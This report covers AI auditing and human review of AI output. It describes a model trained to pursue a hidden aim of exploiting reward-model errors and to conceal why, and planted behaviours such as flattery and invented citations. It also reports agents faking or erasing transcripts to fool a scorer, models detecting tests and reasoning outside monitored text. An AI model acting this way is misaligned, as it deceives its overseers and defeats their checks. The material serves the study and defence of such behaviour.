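Companies often train a chatbot with a reward model, a second model that scores its answers. The chatbot learns to write answers that score highly, and may do so by exploiting the reward model's mistakes. Marks and colleagues made this exploitation their model's hidden aim. The model would do whatever it predicted reward models would score highly, even when this harmed the user.

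*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the two-stage training of a version of Claude Haiku 3.5. The model first learned from synthetic documents about an invented University of Oxford paper, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models supposedly share. These ranged from harmless ones, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate, to dangerous ones, such as an aversion to telling people to see a doctor. The model then learned to act on 47 of these preferences and to conceal why.

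Marks and colleagues checked that the model also acted on preferences the second stage had not rewarded. This suggests it had learned the general aim and not just a list of habits.

Chocolate in a recipe is hardly suspicious, so an auditor could easily notice it and move on. An auditor who collected a dozen such oddities would still have had to work out what connected them.

### What the four teams could see

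The teams did not know the aim or how the researchers had trained the model. They had three days to look for worrying behaviour and its cause. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the aim in time. The fourth team could only send prompts and read the replies, and did not find it.

The successful teams tried to provoke odd behaviour, searched the training data for an explanation, and used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations down into simpler features that people can often label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that success in earlier audits of this model depended crucially on the training data, which contained the documents about the Oxford paper.

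This result is discouraging for outsiders with black-box access, but it comes from a single team, which may have been unlucky or less skilled. The three successful teams had both the weights and the training data, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

The auditors also knew there was something to find. In a real audit, a team that finds nothing after three days has to decide whether to keep looking or conclude that the model is sound. A team that expects a hidden aim will look longer, and may take an innocent oddity more seriously. The experiment did not include a model without a hidden aim, so it could not measure how often auditors would raise a false alarm.

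### Repeating the audit with AI auditors

People can take part in such an experiment only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Researchers have therefore repeated it with AI agents as auditors. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 different combinations of tools, including their own natural language autoencoder, which translates a model's activations into English. With this tool, the agent could find the cause of the behaviour without the training data. Typically, it got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then read translations that described this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders did not reliably help the agent.

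The agent sometimes did worse with access to more training data. When it had only the data from the first stage of training, it often searched for "reward model" and found the Oxford documents almost immediately. It succeeded less often with access to all the training data, because it assumed the problem came from later training and mostly looked there.

The comparison has some weaknesses. An AI model graded the agent's reports using an earlier grading rule, which the researchers had extended to give more credit for evidence from inside the audited model. They calibrated the grader on 22 reports that two of the researchers had graded by hand.

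A larger experiment seems at first to contradict this one. In *AuditBench* (2026), Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, such as flattering users, inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests. They used two ways of planting each behaviour and two ways of training the model not to confess, which gave 56 models. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model and made ten guesses about the planted behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right.

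| Tools available to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many samples of the model writing the user's side | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus many replies whose opening words the auditor had chosen | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus altering activations to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

The three best tools used only the model's output. They worked well because a second AI model wrote a wide variety of prompts. When the agent had to write its own prompts, the same techniques were no better than ordinary chat. Tools that used the models' internal activity helped with some of the easier models but never matched the best output-only tools overall. Altering the activations to increase honesty did harm because it often produced false admissions of faults, which the agent wasted time investigating.

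The agent in AuditBench had to identify what a model did, such as praising only the work of Anthropic's researchers, while the agent in the audit of the reward-model aim had to find out why the model behaved as it did. The translations did not significantly increase the number of odd behaviours the second agent found, but they helped it connect one of them to the underlying cause. An outsider with good tools may therefore find many bad behaviours from outputs alone without knowing what causes them.

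Even this conclusion depends on what "outputs only" means. The best tools in AuditBench worked by choosing the first words of the model's reply or having the model write the user's messages, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow. The tools also added little on the hardest models, which had learned the behaviour from example conversations and then had the stronger training against confessing. The average success rate on these models was 22.2%, and no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Sheshadri and colleagues also cite a 2025 auditing game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately did badly on tests.

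All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so AuditBench can't measure false alarms either. Its models may also be easier to audit than real ones, because training on a single behaviour tends to leave clear traces inside a model. A behaviour that emerges gradually from a company's normal training may be harder to find.

### What stated reasoning leaves out

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text would be excellent audit evidence if it reliably included whatever influenced the answer.

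In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. They asked each question first without a hint and then with one, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model changed its answer to match the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, and the researchers checked whether the written reasoning mentioned the hint. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. An auditor who relied on the reasoning would have missed the hint's influence in most of these cases.

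The hints were artificial, but similar problems appear without them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) used standard questions and looked for contradictions. Suppose a model answers yes to both "Is river A longer than river B?" and "Is river B longer than river A?" and gives a sensible argument each time. At least one of the arguments can't be the real reason for the answer. Models that reason at length were more faithful in this study, but not entirely so.

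Faithfulness also varies with the model, the task and the method of measuring it. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an earlier study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than models that don't reason at length, although that study tested only one type of hint. It also reviews evidence that a model can appear faithful but be hard to monitor because it leaves out important factors. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) is about the gap between open-weight reasoning models' thinking and their answers. Because of this gap, a customer who receives only the answer has less evidence than an auditor who can also read the thinking.

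METR argued in 2025 that written reasoning can be highly informative despite such omissions. A model can copy a hint without writing out any steps, so it can easily leave the hint out of its reasoning. It is much harder to plan a break-in over several hours without writing anything down. OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face incident supports this view. It concluded that a monitor reading the agents' reasoning, if it had been running, would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the break-in.

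But this advantage may be shrinking. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has also reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

Models can also tamper with the text. Henry cites METR's finding that the agents at OpenAI expected a scorer to see their transcripts and looked for ways to fake, change or erase them. About 7% of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small successful alterations, and METR could not rule out that it had missed better ones. As with the logs of AI-run research, an auditor needs a copy that the agent cannot change.

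Written reasoning is therefore more useful for finding a problem than for ruling one out. An auditor has good reason to investigate if an agent writes that it is going to hide a failed test, but learns much less if the agent writes nothing suspicious.

### Translating internal activity into text

Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model's internal numbers mean. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team hoped to explain models completely by breaking them into understandable parts. On 3 December 2026 it announced that it had shifted towards safety work that could produce benefits within 6 to 18 months. The team had found it difficult to explain models fully but useful to translate their internal activity into text. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Google DeepMind's team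 had made a similar change a year earlier, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* explains the main difficulty with translation, which is that nobody knows what an activation really means, so there is no correct translation to compare with. The researchers get around this by training two copies of the model together. The first turns an activation into a short English text. The second sees only that text and tries to reconstruct the original numbers. If the reconstruction is close, the text must have preserved much of the information. They score it as follows:

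score = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction) / (average squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A reconstruction scores 1 if it is perfect and 0 if it is no better than guessing the mean. The translators that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues evaluated scored between 0.6 and 0.8.

In one case, the translations led the researchers to a fault they could confirm. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The translations suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This hypothesis led the researchers to look for the cause in the training data, where they found evidence in prompts that had been translated into English but paired with untranslated answers.

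Without such confirmation, a translation can mislead. One included the false claim that a text mentioned a particular Korean chronicle, when the text was about Korean historical records but did not mention that one. A high score doesn't rule out such errors, because a translation can preserve most of the information and still contain false details. When the researchers deleted single claims from the translations, deleting a true claim generally harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether a particular claim was true. They therefore put more trust in general themes and in claims that recur across neighbouring words.

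Interpretability tools can produce plausible explanations of a network that has learned nothing. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which several common methods did this for networks with random weights. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found apparent responses to social situations in a dead salmon. An auditor can guard against this by running the same tool on a random network, or on a similar model without the suspected fault. If the explanation is the same, it is poor evidence of the fault.

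Evidence from inside a model is useful even when its outputs look fine. Developers sometimes use "unlearning", a kind of training meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. A model treated this way could have passed a test that only asked it questions. Shone and Dunlap also found hidden behaviours by comparing each neuron in a retrained model with the same neuron in the original. An auditor needs the weights of both models to do this.

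### What behavioural tests can miss

Models increasingly detect when they are being tested and may behave differently as a result, so good test results may not carry over to normal use. In a number of standard tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of this detection in Claude Opus 4.6's internal activity when its written reasoning contained none. They can't confirm what the model "believed", but the signs became less common when they made the tests more realistic.

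Rare faults are a problem even if the model behaves normally during the test. Suppose one input in a million triggers a fault. By the usual detection formula, an auditor who sends 10,000 random queries has about a 1% chance of seeing it:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000 ≈ 0.01

Raising that chance to 95% would take about three million queries. But a service that handles ten million similar requests a day would trigger the fault about ten times a day. If the trigger is a secret phrase, the average rate doesn't predict how often the fault will occur, because anyone who knows the phrase can trigger it whenever they like.

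Auditors can improve their chances by choosing queries deliberately. In AuditBench, ordinary chat rarely revealed which models gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. When the agent had these models write the user's side of the conversation, the models invented users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then knew what to test, and it identified the behaviour in 15 of 16 attempts on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another. But this worked only because the text the models wrote revealed the trigger.

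Many organisations can reasonably reply that they don't need to know any of this. A company that uses a model to sort invoices into ten categories needs the sorting to be correct, and it can check a random sample against the right answers. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* makes a related argument for output tests, which show how a system really behaves regardless of how it works inside. Tests are less certain to show this now that models can recognise them, but the company can avoid the problem by sampling invoices the model has already sorted in normal use.

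This reply is convincing when the task is narrow, the correct answer is available, and a single mistake does little damage. One misfiled invoice in a million doesn't justify investigating the model's internals. The reply is much less convincing for an agent that can make payments or change its own records, because one bad action could cost more than the million good ones saved. Few customers could investigate such a model themselves, since they lack the weights and training data. They depend on the developer, or on an outside auditor to whom the developer gives access.

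### Outside audits of AI developers

Illinois is the first US state to require such audits. Its law, SB 315, requires large developers of the most advanced models to hire an independent auditor every year (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The requirement begins on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor examines whether the developer has met its obligations under the law and has adequate internal controls for doing so.

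According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, the law's independence rules bar the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The auditor must also have access to "all materials reasonably necessary to perform the audit", including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the law.

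How far that access extends will depend on what counts as necessary. An auditor can read documents and interview staff to check whether a company followed its own safety procedures. This kind of process audit may not require the weights or the training data. An auditor looking for a hidden aim like the one Marks and colleagues planted would have a strong case for seeing both, but the law doesn't require that investigation.

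The public will also learn less than the auditor. DLA Piper (2026) notes that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted audit report. The developer must keep that report while it deploys the model and for five years afterward.

The federal commitments are vaguer. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary accord with the White House. In December they agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum internal standards for its safety controls by 31 January 2027 (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The companies will set the standards they could be audited against, and the auditors may start before those standards are settled.

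The audits have no completion deadline, and the listed commitments don't specify what the auditors may see. Each company could give its auditor anything from a folder of policies to the model's weights and training data.

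## Trials of whether people catch AI errors when they review

Few organisations that use an AI model can inspect its weights or hire someone who can. Most rely on an employee to read the output before anyone acts on it. This only works if the employee notices the errors, and studies of everyday work seldom show how often that happens. The studies of AI scribes in Californian clinics, for example, counted the doctors' edits but not the errors they missed. Experiments can measure this better because the researchers choose where to put the errors.

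### Doctors who received wrong advice from ChatGPT

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan, run in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. Alongside their usual medical references, they had recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o), which they could read or ignore.

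The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to two groups of 22. One group got ChatGPT's recommendations without errors. For the other, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. Three other physicians, who did not know which group an answer came from, graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

The physicians given error-free advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given some wrong advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The gap was larger for the leading diagnosis score, at 18.3 percentage points. According to the trial's registration, reproduced by MedPath, this score gave 18 points for the best diagnosis, 9 for a reasonable alternative and none for a wrong one, so the second group's 76.1% on this measure is not the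 share of patients they diagnosed correctly.

These averages cover all six patients, but the advice was wrong for only three. If the errors did not affect the other three diagnoses, the gap for the patients with wrong advice was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the loss among those who read the wrong advice was probably larger.

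The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from correct advice helping the first group rather than wrong advice harming the second. It also had no untrained group, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not solve the problem, but not whether the training helped. The sample was small, and half the patients came with wrong advice, which is far more than a physician should see in practice. The scores also do not measure how often physicians caught errors, because a physician could notice an error and still get the diagnosis wrong.

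### Right and wrong answers to trick questions

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) included the missing comparison with people who had no AI. They used seven questions that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known question of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball. Many answer 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents.

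In the first experiment, 121 people answered questions alone and 238 could ask a chatbot. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the correct answer to some randomly chosen questions and the tempting wrong answer to the others, with a short explanation each time. People with access to the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the questions. When it gave them a wrong answer, they submitted that answer 79.8% of the time.

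That figure overstates the chatbot's influence because many people would have chosen the tempting answer anyway, so accuracy is a better measure. The percentages below for people with access to AI include questions they answered without consulting it.

| Share of correct answers | Without AI | With AI, when it was right | With AI, when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
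| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, wrong advice left people about 14 points less accurate than those who worked alone. Access to the chatbot also raised people's self-rated confidence, which averaged 77%, compared with 65% for those without it, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

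The third experiment tested whether payment and feedback would make people check more carefully. Some participants earned 20 cents and a chance to win $20 for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether each answer was right. Those who consulted the chatbot rejected 42.3% of its wrong answers, up from 20.0%, but still accepted more than half.

Payment and feedback also made people more accurate when they worked alone, so the harm from wrong advice did not shrink. Without payment or feedback, people given wrong advice were 12 points less accurate than people without AI. With them, the gap was 19 points, although chance could explain the increase. The experiment also can't separate the effect of payment from the effect of feedback. This matters at work, where employers can offer bonuses but reviewers rarely learn within seconds whether an approval was a mistake.

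### Why reviewers miss errors

Automation bias can affect even people who have the evidence in front of them and know how to read it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists believed a new AI product had suggested a rating for each one. The first 10 suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong.

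People also miss errors made by older automated systems. *Black Box Warning*, an article about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of cases in which software had wrongly diagnosed an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in a quarter of the cases, and it led to unnecessary drugs in 10%.

Reviewers with less expertise find errors harder to recognise. In the mammogram experiment, inexperienced radiologists were right 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8% of the time when it was wrong. With correct suggestions, they did almost as well as the most experienced group, so a manager who saw only those results could not have told who would catch an error. A reviewer from outside the field may be worse off. Stein argues in *When the Machine Is Usually Right* that such a person may not know what a good answer looks like, or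 realise that anything has gone wrong.

Stein's essay also argues that rare errors lower vigilance. People who find nothing wrong for weeks stop looking, so a more reliable system can make each remaining error more likely to go unnoticed. The essay offers no data of its own, and the experiments above can't test the idea because the AI in them was wrong so often. If Stein is right, detection rates in everyday work are lower than the experiments suggest.

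A better model can leave fewer errors after review even if its reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Suppose a model's error rate falls from 10% to 1%, and its reviewers grow complacent and catch 20% of the errors instead of 80%. The error rate after review still falls, from 2% to 0.8%. But for the same amount of reading, the reviewers now catch only 2 errors in every 1,000 statements instead of 80.

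Fluent writing may also mislead reviewers. Clear, well-organised text usually takes a person effort to write, so readers may treat an AI's fluency as a sign of care. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this explanation plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. Shaw and Nave's chatbot gave its wrong answers confidently, but no participants saw a hesitant or clumsy version for comparison.

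In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds per question. The time limit lowered accuracy among people working without AI from 46.9% to 32.6%, but it did not measurably increase how often people who consulted the chatbot accepted its wrong answers (72.3% with the limit, 74.6% without).

Finally, a reviewer may skip the check because nothing happens if they do. This is the main explanation in *When humans stop thinking* (Le and Kunz, 2026), the study of service workers that Axios described. Le and Kunz argue that people check less when they don't expect to have to justify their decisions, which is a narrower claim than Axios's summary that nobody pays attention to the errors.

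In one of six experiments, participants compared four AI-written social media posts with facts about a clothing shop. Two posts were wrong, including one that said the shop never closed. Some participants were told they would have to justify their decisions to a manager, while others were told the posts would go straight to the client. Participants who felt less accountable scored higher on a measure of complacency, and those with higher scores were more likely to accept the wrong posts.

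Le and Kunz's evidence doesn't establish their claim that a lack of accountability is the primary driver of this complacency. Their main analyses use how accountable participants said they felt, not the instructions they were randomly assigned, so other differences between participants could explain part of the link. In the one experiment limited to retail workers, which had 160 participants, felt accountability explained only 6% of the variation in complacency. Its effect was strongest in another experiment, when participants had both a complicated task and several urgent jobs waiting.

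What people are accountable for may also affect how readily they trust AI output. In the last experiment, complacent participants were more inclined to trust a faulty AI-written letter when they expected their employer to judge whether they had followed the procedure, but not when they expected the employer to judge the result. Ontario's scribes did not require doctors to tick a box confirming that they had reviewed a note. Such a box makes doctors accountable for the procedure.

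### More code than reviewers can read

A company can also produce more AI output than its reviewers can handle. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company reached its goal in the tenth month.

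By then there were 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them. The share of changes that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer from about 39% to 21%. Meanwhile, the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32% while the total number of changes tripled, so the number of unreviewed changes rose about ninefold. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment.

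The company did not see an obvious drop in quality. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with bug fixes than with new features. An approval without comment can also follow a careful reading. AI-written changes that people did review drew about 9% more human comments than other changes and took about 20% longer to get from first review to approval, which suggests that some reviewers were still paying attention. But reversals and quick fixes are crude measures, as He and colleagues acknowledge, and they miss undiscovered security holes and hard-to-maintain code.

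### Where AI helped radiologists find more cancers

The best evidence that people and AI can work well together comes from breast screening in Sweden. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial with about 106,000 women. It compared radiologists working with AI to the standard practice of two radiologists reading each scan without it.

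Screening with AI found 80.5% of the cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. In both groups, 98.5% of healthy women correctly got a clear result. HealthDay's *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate* (2026) reports that doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers between screenings per 1,000 women screened with AI, and 1.76 per 1,000 women screened without it. The difference, about 82 cancers against 93, is small enough to be due to chance. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, reports that AI also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44.2%.

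The radiologists read the scans themselves rather than approving a finished answer. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes how the AI first estimated the risk from each scan. One radiologist then read the scans with low or intermediate risk, and two read those with high risk. About 90% of scans went to a single radiologist, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. If the AI gave a low score to a scan with a cancer, the woman lost the second reader, but one radiologist still read her scan.

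A doctor who signs an AI-written note starts from the AI's version and usually has no recording to compare it with, whereas a radiologist has the original image. The Swedish system also concentrated the extra human effort where errors were most likely. Automation bias could still have affected the radiologists, because the AI gave them decision support. The trial measured the combined result, so it can't show how much of the gain came from sorting the scans and how much from this support.

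The Swedish result is compatible with the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They measured what happens when AI is wrong, while the trial measured the average over ordinary scans, on which AI is usually right. Shaw and Nave's first experiment shows how much this matters. If the chatbot is right in a share q of cases, the average accuracy of people with access to it is:

71.0q + 31.5(1 − q)

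This exceeds the 45.8% people achieved alone whenever q is above about 0.36. People can therefore be bad at catching an AI's errors and still do better with it than without it. If the chatbot were right 90% of the time, they would average about 67%, much better than working alone but much worse than accepting its every answer. These numbers apply only to that set of trick questions, but they show why better average results are poor evidence that reviewers catch errors.

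*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial, in ordinary medical practice, of a chatbot that patients used before specialist appointments. The researchers could not reliably distinguish the notes of doctors whose patients had used the chatbot from those of other doctors. This is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the doctors were not simply copying the chatbot's text. But they may have ignored the chatbot, and the comparison doesn't show whether they would have caught its mistakes.

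### Tested ways to improve checking

Warnings about specific answers helped in one trial. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* had almost the same design as the trial by Qazi and colleagues, with 72 physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the model's recommendations again contained deliberate errors. One group of physicians saw only the recommendations. The other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and an accuracy rating for each recommendation, colour-coded red, amber or green. Each rating was the average of ratings from three AI models from different families.

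The physicians with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The benefit could therefore be small, and the trial can't separate the effects of the benchmark figure and the traffic light. The method needs three extra model runs for each answer, which costs little compared with a doctor's time. The three models had to recognise errors that researchers had planted. The method's weakness is that the light is also AI output, so if all three models share a mistake with ChatGPT, the doctor will see a reassuring light beside a wrong answer.

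Another approach is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer, so that it can't influence their first judgement. In ScreenTrustCAD, another Swedish breast-screening study, radiologists read the scans without seeing the AI's results. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. This shows that independent reading can work, but the study didn't test showing radiologists the AI's results first, so it can't show whether the order caused the gain.

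Deciding before seeing the AI's output also takes a lot of work, because the person has to do the whole task. This approach still saves work in breast screening, where the AI replaces a second radiologist, but it saves little where only one person did the job before. Axios describes a Yale study in which first-year medical students had to write their own notes before they could use AI drafts to revise them. The students generally maintained the quality of their notes.

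Showing the evidence beside each claim should make checking quicker. For example, a reviewer of a medical note could click on "no known allergies" and hear that part of the recording. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, supports this indirectly by reporting that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify. It also reports that AI explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias and sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations, so the evidence should come directly from the source, not from the model's description of it. Neither finding measures how much showing the evidence would help. This approach also doesn't help reviewers catch omissions, and somebody has to pay to store the sources and link them to the claims.

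An organisation can also plant known errors in the documents its reviewers receive, as the researchers did in these trials. The trials used planted errors only to measure performance, so they don't show that planting them makes reviewers more alert. The closest evidence is Shaw and Nave's third experiment, in which people rejected more wrong answers when they received payment and immediate feedback. An organisation that plants errors can give such feedback because it already knows the right answers.

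Estimating how often a reviewer catches errors requires a lot of reading. If a reviewer catches 30 of 50 planted errors, the detection rate is 60%, plus or minus about 14 points. With one planted error in every 50 documents, the reviewer has to read 2,500 documents to produce that estimate. Somebody also has to remove every planted error, including the ones the reviewer missed, before the document reaches a patient or a court. The planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a reviewer who catches every absurd dose may still overlook a plausible one, or a diagnosis that the AI left out.

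## Utah's staged loosening of doctors' checks on AI prescriptions

Most organisations can't afford to check every AI output indefinitely, so they eventually have to decide how much checking to drop. On 5 October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in Utah in which an AI system prescribes acne treatments. Doctors approve every prescription at first, later review prescriptions after the AI has issued them, and finally check only a sample. The company and state regulators decided on these stages before the first patient signed up.

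### Two pilots

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) reports that patients aged 18 or over verify their identity, fill in a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes, the app produces a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) reports that the pilot covers only mild to moderate acne, and severe or complex cases go to a doctor. The AI may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin.

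An earlier pilot, by the company Doctronic, began in January 2026 and renews prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) includes the company's plan, in which a patient photographs the pill bottle or an old label. The system compares the photo with pharmacy records, asks about side effects, allergies and other drugs, and then approves the renewal or passes the case to a doctor.

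| | Nolla | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | First 100 patients, by two doctors | First 250 patients, by one doctor |
| Review afterwards | Every case up to 500 patients, at least weekly | Every case for the next 1,000 patients |
| Sampling | 10% of prescriptions each month, plus every escalation or side effect | 5–10% of renewals each month |
| Drugs | Topical acne treatments | 192 common drugs, none of them controlled substances |

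Doctronic's AI makes the easier decision, because a doctor has already chosen the drug. But its list of drugs includes blood thinners and a drug for irregular heartbeat, so a mistake could be serious. Nolla's AI has to assess the patient's skin itself, but a wrong cream is less likely to do lasting damage.

### What the agreements require

Practising medicine in Utah normally requires a licence. According to *Understanding Utah’s AI Sandbox*, a guide from the state's AI office, the office can suspend such rules for a trial of up to 12 months. A company can ask to extend the trial twice, the guide adds. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law doesn't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration has signalled it won't intervene.

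The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) limits Nolla to the services in its proposal, and all parties must sign any change. Nolla may not use its terms of service to avoid liability for harm caused by the AI's output, or imply that the state endorses its product. Doctronic's patients also keep their right to sue. Liability gives both companies a reason to be careful, but it mostly helps patients after something has gone wrong.

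A Doctronic patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The system should also refer a case to a doctor if the information conflicts or the case is too complex, but this works only if the AI recognises the problem. Pharmacists provide a more independent check. Each renewal is marked as coming from an AI, and they can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

Every month, Doctronic must report how many renewals its AI approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It must also report any harm from a renewal, but only if it learns of the harm. Nolla files monthly reports too. These reports are largely the companies' own accounts, though the AI office says in *Understanding Utah's AI Sandbox* that it doesn't "just take a company’s word for it" and uses independent experts. Nolla may share case data with outside auditors vetted by the state, provided the data don't identify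 patients. That condition could be hard to meet, because much of the evidence is photographs of patients' faces.

Either Doctronic or the state can end the renewal pilot at any time and for any reason. The company's plan lists measures such as agreement with doctors but sets no pass mark for any of them. Nolla's plan is stricter, requiring 95% agreement with doctors, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state before it can move to the next stage. These targets govern when checking can loosen, but a pilot also needs an error rate at which checking tightens again.

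### What each stage can prevent

Of the three stages, only the one requiring approval beforehand lets a doctor stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient. A doctor who reviews prescriptions afterwards can only find the mistake and try to repair it. With a weekly review, a patient could use the wrong acne cream for several days before anyone notices. That may be acceptable, but a patient who should have stopped taking a blood thinner could bleed during those days.

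Sampling gives each patient very little protection. Suppose, for illustration, that a doctor notices 70% of the wrong prescriptions they review. In the first stage, two doctors who make their mistakes independently would together catch 91% (1 − 0.3²). In the second stage, one doctor would find 70%, but only after the patient has the prescription. With a 10% sample, the doctor would find only 7%. The other 93% would go unnoticed unless the patient had a side effect or someone referred the case to a doctor. The sample is mainly useful for estimating how often the AI is wrong.

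### What 100 or 500 cases can prove

If doctors find no errors in the first 100 cases, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the error rate. After 500 cases without an error, the limit is about 0.6%. An error rate of 0.6% would mean wrong prescriptions for 60 of the next 10,000 patients.

If doctors notice only a share d of the errors, the limit becomes:

95% upper bound on the error rate ≈ 3/(n × d)

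With d at 0.7, the limits rise to about 4.3% and 0.9%. To bring the second limit back to 0.6%, the doctors would have to review about 714 cases instead of 500.

Nolla can move to the next stage with 95% agreement, which allows five disagreements in the first 100 cases. A system that doctors would disagree with 8% of the time in the long run still has about an 18% chance of passing. Some disagreements will be harmless, as when a doctor would have preferred a different cream, so the state would learn more from a list of the disagreements than from the percentage. Agreement doesn't prove that a prescription is right, since the doctors see the AI's answer and may defer to it.

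The requirement of no serious adverse events is also less demanding than it sounds. If 500 patients have none, the true rate could still be about one in 170. Long experience with the drugs is much better evidence that serious reactions are rare.

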